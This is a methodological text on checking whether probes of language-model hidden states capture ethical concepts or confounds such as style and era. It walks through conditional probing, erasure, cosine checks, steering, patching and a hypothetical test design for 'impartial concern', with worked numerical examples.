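Researchers often subtract a baseline's accuracy from the probe's. This can hide what the hidden states contribute if the two get different texts right. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed training one probe on the baseline B alone and another on the baseline and the hidden state h together:

plain difference = performance(h) − performance(B)

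conditional performance = performance(B and h) − performance(B and zeros)

The zeros only fill the place of the hidden state, so both probes have inputs of the same size. The comparison now measures what the hidden state adds to the baseline, without penalizing the hidden state for lacking information that the baseline already supplies.

In the two-coordinate model with r = 0.9, suppose the baseline records each text's style exactly. Style alone predicts the label correctly for 95% of texts. A probe on the hidden states gets about 94%, partly because it has to infer style from a noisy entry. The plain difference is −1 point, which suggests that the hidden states add nothing to the baseline. A probe given both the hidden states and the recorded style gets 96%, so the conditional performance is +1 point.

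A one-point gain in accuracy still looks small, because style alone labels 95% of the texts correctly. Hewitt and colleagues measured performance in bits of uncertainty about the label, which also takes the probe's confidence into account. In the example, knowing the style leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and the hidden states remove 0.12 bits of that, or about 41%.

The conditional probing experiments used each word's embedding, which doesn't depend on the surrounding sentence, as the baseline. For coarse part-of-speech tags in ELMo, the plain difference from the baseline was 0.20 bits at the first contextual layer and 0.16 at the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, the plain difference suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the deeper layers, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word itself fades. For sentiment,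 conditioning did not change the results.

For an ethical concept, the baseline should include the suspected confounds, measured accurately. Suppose the hidden states encode style but not the concept, and the baseline records style correctly in only 80% of texts. The baseline then predicts the label correctly for 77% of texts, and adding the hidden states raises this to 93%. Conditional probing would show a gain of 16 points, but only because the hidden states measure style more accurately than the baseline does. Estimated dates can cause the same problem because they measure era imperfectly.

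Conditional probing cannot detect a concept if the confound always matches the label. In the slavery passages, the period already determines the label, so the hidden states cannot add information about it. The result would be zero even if the hidden states represented impartial concern perfectly.

### Excess separability

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) combines a shuffled-label test with a strong surface classifier to test whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. A probe is trained to separate questions the model may have seen from questions it hasn't, but the two sets may also differ as texts. In WikiMIA, a common dataset for this purpose, the two sets come from different periods, and a classifier with no access to the model's hidden states separated them with about 85.5% accuracy.

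Braun's surface classifier used averaged word embeddings, word fragments, simple counts such as length, and measures of how well an independent model predicted each text. Excess separability at a layer is the probe's accuracy minus this classifier's accuracy. The protocol also includes running the whole procedure on random labels, where any excess would indicate a leak.

In simulations, the probe's excess accuracy over the surface-feature classifier was a poor test. Braun generated data in which the hidden states contained nothing beyond the surface difference, so every detection was a false alarm. False alarms occurred in 3% of trials with 96 surface features and in 99% with 1,200. With more features, the classifier had more weights to estimate from the same number of texts, and its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, so the probe seemed to beat it more often.

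A word-count classifier with 20,000 words and 800 training passages could have the same weakness. The researcher should tune it as carefully as the probe and try smaller vocabularies, because even a weak probe can look good next to a badly trained baseline.

Braun therefore tested how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. The test gives each layer a weight, and the weights add up to zero, so the surface classifier's accuracy cancels out. But surface differences may be easier to read in some layers than in others. To correct for this, Braun split questions the model had not seen into two groups that differed on a surface feature, trained probes to separate them, and subtracted the resulting pattern. In a simulation where surface differences became easier to read in later layers, the correction reduced false alarms from 72% to 5%.

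The correction was noisy on real models. Braun examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. One of four tests looked significant (p = 0.0075). But when Braun repeated the correction with different random splits, the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled-label results. Including this variation raised p to 0.0745, and Braun drew no conclusion.

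The accuracy of an ordinary baseline is also an estimate, so the researcher should test the difference between probe and baseline on the same texts. Suppose the probe classifies 186 of 200 test passages correctly and a word-count classifier gets 178. Only the passages on which they disagree help show which is more accurate. If only the probe is right on 18 passages and only the word-count classifier is right on 10, two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time. The four-point advantage is therefore weak evidence that the probe is better, and even weaker if the passages come from a few documents or topics.

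### Replacing a word with a meaningless marker

A control dataset can test whether a probe depends on one particular word. For *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) wrote 625 pairs of harmful and safe statements that use negation. The word "not" appeared in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so it hardly predicted the label. In the control dataset, they replaced "not" with "ttt", turning "Men should not show vulnerability" into "Men should ttt show vulnerability".

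Their probes used contrast-consistent search, a method that finds a direction without labels. It adds "Yes" and "No" to each statement and looks for a direction along which the two versions get opposite and confident scores. From these scores they calculated a contradiction index:

CI = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

Here p is the probe's score between 0 and 1. The index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. For example, if the two statements score 0.92 and 0.14 with "Yes", and 0.08 and 0.86 with "No", the index is 0.20. If they score 0.85 and 0.88 with "Yes", and 0.15 and 0.12 with "No", the index is 0.77.

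In the larger models, the index differed by 0.322 on average between the "not" and "ttt" datasets, but by only 0.073 between the "not" dataset and one that also included freer rewordings. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to meaningful negation rather than surface patterns.

The first half of this conclusion is plausible, but the control doesn't fully establish it. Replacing "not" removes both the word and its meaning and leaves an odd sentence that the model has probably never seen. Either change could disturb the probe. Other placeholder tokens also reduced accuracy in models that had separated the statements well, but they had no consistent effect on the index in small models.

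The control is more informative when the separation survives. A DeBERTa model fine-tuned to detect hate speech kept a similar pattern under all conditions, even with "ttt", so its separation may come from other words in the statements.

The researcher could use the same method on impartial concern. In "Seat the foreign guests in the shade, because the heat hurts them as it hurts us", she could replace the reason with meaningless filler of the same length, and do the same in the version about good manners, so that the two texts become identical. If she did this across a whole dataset and the probe could still predict the original labels, it would be using information outside the reasons.

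### Erasing a confound

Instead of comparing the probe with a baseline, a researcher can try to remove the confound from the hidden states. Erasure finds a direction for the unwanted property, scales it to length 1 to get u, and subtracts each hidden state's component along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

The result of erasing style depends on the data used to find the style direction u. In the two-coordinate model with a = 1, b = 2 and r = 0.9, the average hidden state is (0.9, 2) for texts in modern style and (−0.9, −2) for texts in old-fashioned style. The first entry is nonzero because most modern texts also have the concept. The estimated style direction is therefore proportional to (0.9, 2), and erasing it leaves only the component along (2, −0.9).

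In texts with the concept, that component averages

(2 × 1 − 0.9 × 2) / √(2² + 0.9²) = 0.09 if the style matches the label

(2 × 1 + 0.9 × 2) / √(2² + 0.9²) = 1.73 if the style opposes the label

The noise still has variance 1, so a new probe correctly classifies Φ(0.09) = 54% of matching texts and Φ(1.73) = 96% of opposing ones. On data like the training set, its accuracy is 0.95 × 54% + 0.05 × 96%, or about 56%, compared with the 84% it would reach using the concept alone.

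Erasure doesn't fully remove style either. On style-balanced texts, a classifier could still recover the style from the remaining component 71% of the time. A check on the original data could miss this, because the remaining component averages zero for both styles in that data.

Estimating the style direction from other data gives different results:

| Correlation of style and label in the data used to find the style direction | Accuracy after erasure, on data with r = 0.9 | Accuracy after erasure, on style-balanced data |
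|---|---|---|
| 0 (crossed data) | 84% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 79% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 75% |
| 1 | 52% | 73% |

With crossed data, the style direction is (0, 2), and erasing it leaves the concept intact. For the impartial-concern probe, the researcher would need old and modern texts, with equal numbers of each stance in each period. She couldn't use her original passages because their period always matches their label, which makes the period direction identical to the probe direction. Erasing it would reduce accuracy on similar passages to 50%, and she might wrongly conclude that the hidden states had contained information only about period.

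Kumar and colleagues found the same danger in null-space removal, which trains a classifier for the unwanted property and erases the direction it uses. When the unwanted property correlates with the label of interest, this can damage the features the researcher wants to keep. In the extreme case, the classifier relies entirely on those features, so the first step removes them and leaves the unwanted property untouched. This may also be why Fomin's harmfulness probe became slightly worse after the removal of 16 directions that identified the source.

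### Cosines as evidence against a confound

A quick check for a confound is to calculate the cosine between the probe direction and a direction for the suspected property. An independent experimenter did this for a direction meant to represent "pro-human values" in OLMo-3-32B, which came from a logistic regression on 135 contrast pairs about values such as fairness and privacy. Its cosine was about 0.000 with a direction for sentiment, 0.001 with one for text length, and 0.15 with one for taking action rather than staying passive. The experimenter concluded that the direction did not mainly represent any of these properties.

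Small cosines are weak evidence because nearly all pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have small cosines. This model's hidden states have 5,120 entries, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√5,120, or 0.014. The cosine of 0.15 is more than ten times that, so it is unlikely to be chance.

Nor does 0.15 show that the overlap is minor. Estimation errors can make two measurements of the same direction look almost unrelated. Return to the model with 4,096 entries, and suppose two researchers each calculate a difference of means from their own 800 style-balanced texts. The true half-difference has squared length 1, and the random part of each estimate has squared length of about 5.12. The expected cosine is about

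1 / (1 + 5.12) = 0.16

although both are measuring the same concept. In the project itself, two other methods applied to the same pairs gave directions with cosines of only 0.40 to 0.44 with the chosen one.

Two probes can give strongly correlated scores even when their directions are known exactly and are at right angles. Suppose two entries of the hidden state each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.8 across texts. If one probe uses only the first entry and the other only the second, their directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine of zero, but their scores correlate at 0.8. Researchers should therefore check the correlation between scores on real texts as well as the cosine between directions.

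The sentiment and length checks have a further problem. The experimenter had already projected sentiment and length out of the direction before calculating the cosines. If s is a sentiment direction of length 1 and d is the original probe direction, the new direction is d − (d · s)s, and

(d − (d · s)s) · s = d · s − d · s = 0

for any d at all. Checking the cosine with s afterwards only confirms the arithmetic. The experimenter recognised this and built another sentiment direction from separate texts, which is a better test. But if the two sentiment directions had a cosine of 0.9, removing one would limit the possible cosine with the other to 0.44. Some of the independence is therefore lost, and sentiment that lies along other directions could still affect the score.

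A more direct test is to change the suspected property in the texts and measure how the score changes. The experimenter wrote six pairs of texts describing equally assertive behaviour, with one text in each pair respectful and the other humiliating. The direction ranked the respectful text higher in all six pairs, with an average gap about 0.72 times as large as in the training pairs. Random guessing would get all six right with probability 1/64, so this is fair evidence that the direction doesn't just represent assertiveness.

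These six pairs can't rule out sentiment, because respect is also more pleasant than humiliation. Testing for sentiment would require pairs in which the kinder act involves less pleasant events, such as telling a friend about a serious illness instead of flattering him. A few dozen such pairs would be stronger evidence against a sentiment confound than a cosine of 0.000.

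## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can beat every baseline even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can change the hidden states while the model is running. They can add or remove the probe direction, or copy hidden states from the model's run on one text into its run on another.

### Adding, removing and copying

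Researchers call adding a direction steering. They scale the probe direction to length 1 to get u, choose a layer and a strength α, and replace each hidden state h at that layer with

h′ = h + αu

The later layers then work from h′. The researcher records how the output changes, for example how much more likely the model is to answer "yes" to a moral question. If the answer changes more than it does with random directions of the same length, something along u affects it, but that could be the concept or any confound mixed into u.

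If steering doesn't change the model's answer, the model may still use the concept in another form. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) separates concepts that are absent from a layer from concepts that the layer encodes non-linearly, for which adding a difference of means fails. All five families of factual concepts it tested in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B were encoded non-linearly. Failed steering also doesn't rule out confounds in the probe, because the probe may read tone even if tone doesn't affect the model's answer.

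Ablation, or removing a direction, is the same operation as erasure, done while the model is running. If the model's answers get worse, they depended on something along u, which again may be a confound. If the answers don't get worse, the model may hold the same information along other directions.

Copying, or patching, needs two versions of a text, A and B. The researcher runs the model on A and saves the hidden state at one layer and token. She then runs it on B with the saved state in place of B's own, and calculates

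recovery = (patched answer to B − normal answer to B) / (answer to A − normal answer to B)

Suppose the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" is 6 for A and −2 for B, and the patch raises B's to 4. The patch closes 6 points of the 8-point gap, a recovery of 75%, so the copied state carries much of what makes the two answers differ. But the patch copies every difference between the texts. If A is also warmer in tone, she can't tell which difference mattered. With a crossed design, she can patch between texts that differ only in stance, then between texts that differ only in tone.

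A patch at the last token of a late layer may simply copy a finished answer. To test the probe itself, she should copy only the part along its direction:

h′ = h_B + ((h_A − h_B) · u)u

Low recovery doesn't show that the model ignores the information, because it may reach the answer from other tokens.

### Why successful steering doesn't identify the concept

In the two-coordinate model with r = 0.9, the difference-of-means direction is (1, 1.8), or (0.49, 0.87) at length 1. Adding it with strength α moves the hidden state by 0.49α along the concept and 0.87α along style. Suppose a language model's moral answer depends on only one of these entries, with a weight of 1. Steering then changes the answer by 0.49α if that entry is the concept and by 0.87α if it is style, so it changes the answer more when the answer doesn't depend on the concept at all.

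Many different vectors can also have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that small changes affect the output in some directions and not in others. Adding a direction that has no effect to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same result. They also built vectors for traits such as formality and sentiment by two methods. The cosine between the two vectors for a trait was between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the outputs differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors that barely changed the output would also produce similar outputs, so the comparison is informative only where steering has a clear effect relative to no steering.

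Yu and colleagues steered two models with their moral-foundation vectors and measured the models' answers to a moral questionnaire. In Llama, adding the care vector steadily raised the care score, while adding the authority vector raised the authority score less than a fifth as fast. Accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The vectors therefore affect moral answers, but a vector that made the model more likely to agree with any statement would also raise a questionnaire score, and might not lower accuracy on the knowledge test. Measuring each vector's effect on all five foundations would help rule this out.

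A direction that changes a model's moral answers can also change its other answers. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, adding one direction at the last token moved moral, other normative and descriptive judgments alike in all 14 models. This fits the finding that patched attention heads had equal shares on moral and other norms. If the researchers had measured only moral answers, they could have called it a moral direction. Interpreting the failed attempt to steer with ETHICS probes, which shifted the choice between answer letters without improving it, also required a second measurement.

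### Comparing a vector with its competitor

In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) tested steering vectors for two rival theories. In Kantian deontology, an act is right or wrong according to the rule behind it, while in act utilitarianism only the resulting welfare counts. To make each vector, they subtracted a model's hidden states under a neutral instruction from its hidden states under an instruction to apply the theory. They then added the vectors to the hidden states of three models as they answered new moral dilemmas, and another model scored every response from 0 to 1 for how much it used each theory.

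Instructions moved the requested theory's score 0.75 to 1 point further than its rival's, whereas the vectors moved both scores alike. Even at the highest strength in the main experiment, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors differed by at most a few hundredths of a point on either score. At the lower strength, in a fifth to more than half of the matched pairs, the two vectors produced identical responses.

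The geometry explains why. The two vectors can be written as

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s is the part they share and d the part that separates them. The separating part made up only 5% to 8% of a vector's squared length, which for vectors of equal length means a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework. Each instruction had asked for a framework as well as naming one, and the request dominated both vectors.

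Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones, built in the same way, moved responses towards those tones, so a vector can pass this test. The ethical result is based on 32 dilemmas and scores from language models. The two scoring models agreed only weakly about Kantian reasoning, though the word-for-word matches don't depend on any scorer.

Comparing with random directions wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a vector for ethical reasoning in general can easily outperform them. They still belong in the experiment because they can have effects of their own. In Xu and Sun's models, they lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one.

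The researcher should therefore measure moral answers, non-moral judgments and style in the same experiment. She should steer with the probe direction, random directions and a direction for each suspected confound, all at the same vector length, and compare the effects. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports such a comparison for a direction meant to represent whether a user wants feedback, where the suspected confound was the reply's opening phrase. Steering towards that phrase with a vector of the same length didn't reproduce the effect, and in one model the effect was just as large when the first sentence wasn't counted. This is good evidence that the opening phrase doesn't explain the effect, but it doesn't address confounds that the study didn't test.

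### Why removing one direction isn't enough

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a model may still need the information a probe reads even if removing the probe direction doesn't change the model's behavior, because the information is usually still there. Suppose a model writes a property y into two entries, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first. Removing that entry leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe and the model can both still read y from the second entry.

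Worse answers don't show that the model needs y, either. If the model happens to read the first entry, its answers get worse even though y is still available, so the damage shows only that the model depends on that entry.

Jiang tested this on formal tasks with exact answers, such as tracking whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones so far. After removing one direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered hidden states. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within two percentage points of the original probe's.

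To remove more of the information, Jiang repeated null-space removal until no linear probe beat chance or the procedure reached a preset limit. On two of the three formal tasks, removing one direction had reduced the small models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set of directions reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model type. Removing random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%.

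On the third task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in layers with only 128 entries. Removing random sets of that size reduced performance by 31% to 64%, so comparisons with smaller sets were more informative. In larger pretrained models, the procedure often reached its limit before the probes fell to chance. Even a complete linear erasure can leave information in a non-linear form.

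The refit check applies equally to ethical concepts and needs only one more probe. The effects may differ in size from Jiang's, because Jiang's models were trained to compute exactly the property the probes read, while a language model can answer many moral questions without tracking impartial concern.

On the slavery passages, the procedure would remove era, topic and tone along with stance. As with any erasure, the researcher should therefore use crossed data to find the directions to remove, then check that new probes can still read tone and era. She should also compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of tone or era directions, because removing random directions doesn't control for confounds.

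### Information that a model contains but may not use

*Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, combines a probe with all but the first of these interventions. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B on 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each with a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. The models answered whether the actions were justified.

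A probe distinguished sympathetic from condemning versions of a dilemma with 92% accuracy in the base model and 97% in the tuned one, with all versions of each dilemma held out together. The sympathetic version raised the tuned model's score for "Yes" relative to "No" by 12.18 on average, but the base model's by only 0.04 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.16).

The researchers then calculated the cosine between the framing direction (the difference of means between sympathetic and condemning versions) and the judgment direction, which raises "Yes" relative to "No" in the output. At layer 25, the cosine was 0.31 in the tuned model and 0.04 in the base model, an 8.4-fold difference. This ratio doesn't measure effects on the answers, and it is unstable because the smaller cosine is close to zero. Cosines between random directions in a hidden state with 2,560 entries have a standard deviation of 0.02.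 If the base model's cosine had been 0.02, the ratio would have been about 15.

Three causal tests support the claim that the tuned model uses the framing:

| Intervention in the tuned model | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last token's hidden state at layer 20 from the condemning version into the sympathetic one | 89% recovery | 52% in the other direction |
| Remove four framing directions at layer 20, excluding the judgment direction | Gap in answers shrinks by 82% | At most 23% for 20 random sets |
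| Replace the output of ten attention heads with its average | Gap shrinks by 59% | Almost no change for random heads |

These tests weren't run on the base model, so the evidence that it doesn't use the framing is its unchanged answers and the low cosine similarity. A base model may not treat the prompt as a question to answer, and it might still use the framing when it continues the story. It is therefore safest to claim only that the base model doesn't use the framing in yes-or-no judgments.

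It is also uncertain what the tuned model uses. In the sympathetic version of one dilemma, a man who destroys most of the world explains that every nation had agreed to exterminate his people. A refugee boy who dies in the attack narrates the condemning version. The two texts therefore differ in narrator and in the facts they mention, as well as in sympathy. When the researchers held register, length and emotional vocabulary fixed in ten dilemmas, the tuned model's answers still shifted by 10.78, which is good evidence against a pure style effect. In 17 of the 100 dilemmas, 15 of them told by the wrongdoer, the sympathetic version made the answer less favourable, which wouldn't happen if the model only followed a sympathetic tone. But neither result separates the effect of the framing from the effect of the facts.

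For a probe of impartial concern, the study is a reason to test the particular model that will be used. High probe accuracy in a base model wouldn't show that the concept affects the model's judgments, and finding no effect in the base model wouldn't rule one out in its tuned version.

### How the direction changes with the prompt

All these tests depend on how the researcher obtained the direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël measured this dependence for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's sense that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six prompts that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts, and computed a difference-of-means direction from each pair.

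Directions from the same pair of prompts but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different pairs had a mean cosine of 0.37. More task texts would therefore have made each direction more precise but no less dependent on the prompt. Changing one prompt could also reverse a conclusion. When Noël replaced a prompt describing an agent in the middle of a job with one describing a private chat, the correlation between probe score and model size across the same four models went from +0.94 to −0.82.

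About 27% of a direction's squared length was common to all the pairs. The test prompts accounted for 40% and the ordinary-use prompts for 32%. If the parts specific to different prompts are unrelated, averaging the directions over all 36 pairs divides each of those shares by six. The common part then makes up

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.40/6 + 0.32/6) = 69%

of the average direction. For impartial concern, the researcher could likewise vary the instruction before each passage and the words after it, and average the directions. She should also steer with the separate directions to see whether their effects agree, since Noël didn't test any causal effects. Averaging can't remove a confound that all the prompts share, such as the request to apply some framework in Xu and Sun's vectors.

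### A test set for impartial concern

In the hypothetical experiment, the researcher collects 200 new passages on topics that she didn't use for training. They cover the eight combinations of stance (impartial or partial), tone (warm or curt) and era (1840s or 2010s), with 25 passages each. After each passage, the model answers yes-or-no questions about what the writer would do:

- Would the writer send a doctor to the foreign camp?
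- Would the writer send a doctor to the next street?
- Would the writer mend a leaking roof before winter?

She words half the questions so that "no" is the helpful or sensible answer, which prevents a general preference for "yes" from looking like concern. The model also continues each passage, and separate classifiers rate the continuation's warmth and estimate its date.

Before intervening, she checks that the model predicts more help for outsiders after impartial passages than after partial ones. If it doesn't, she has no evidence from these questions that the model uses the concept, and so nothing to explain. She then adds directions to the model's activations, all at the same length: her original probe direction, a new one trained on crossed passages with several prompts, and directions for tone and era. The changes below are invented, and those in answers and warmth are in standard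 deviations.

| Direction added | Help for outsiders | Help for own group | Non-moral answers | Warmth | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | +0.70 | +0.22 | +0.15 | +0.80 | +60 years |
| New probe | +0.80 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +4 years |
| Tone | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.25 | +1.20 | 0 years |
| Era | +0.40 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +80 years |
| Largest change from 20 random directions | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5 years |

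If she looked only at help for outsiders, both probes would seem to work. The era direction also raises help for outsiders, perhaps because the model associates modern writing with more concern for foreigners. Tone raises help for both groups.

She can estimate how much of each probe's effect comes from tone and era by finding the mixture of those two directions that changes warmth and date as much as the probe does. For the original probe, this mixture would raise help for outsiders by about 0.48, more than two-thirds of the observed 0.70. For the new probe, it would account for only 0.07 of 0.80. The calculation assumes that the effects of the two directions are additive, which she can check by adding the mixture itself and measuring the result.

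The other interventions should give matching results if the new probe reads impartial concern and the model uses it:

| Intervention | If the model uses impartial concern | If the effect comes from tone or era |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions found on crossed passages, until a new probe fails | Answers about outsiders depend much less on the passage's stance, while warmth and date stay the same | Warmth or date changes, and removing tone or era directions has a similar effect on the answers |
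| Copy the part along the probe direction between passages that differ only in stance | Predicted help for outsiders changes, but not help for the writer's own group | Little change |
| Copy the same part between passages that differ only in tone or era | Little change | Predicted help for outsiders changes |

As in her earlier tests, she should decide beforehand how large a change will count as an effect, and report each topic separately. If adding the direction has the expected effect but removing it doesn't, the model can respond to the direction without needing it for these questions. If removing it has the expected effect only on questions about famine and prisoners, she has evidence that the model uses a representation of concern for suffering outsiders, but no evidence yet that it uses the same representation for trade or fishing rights.
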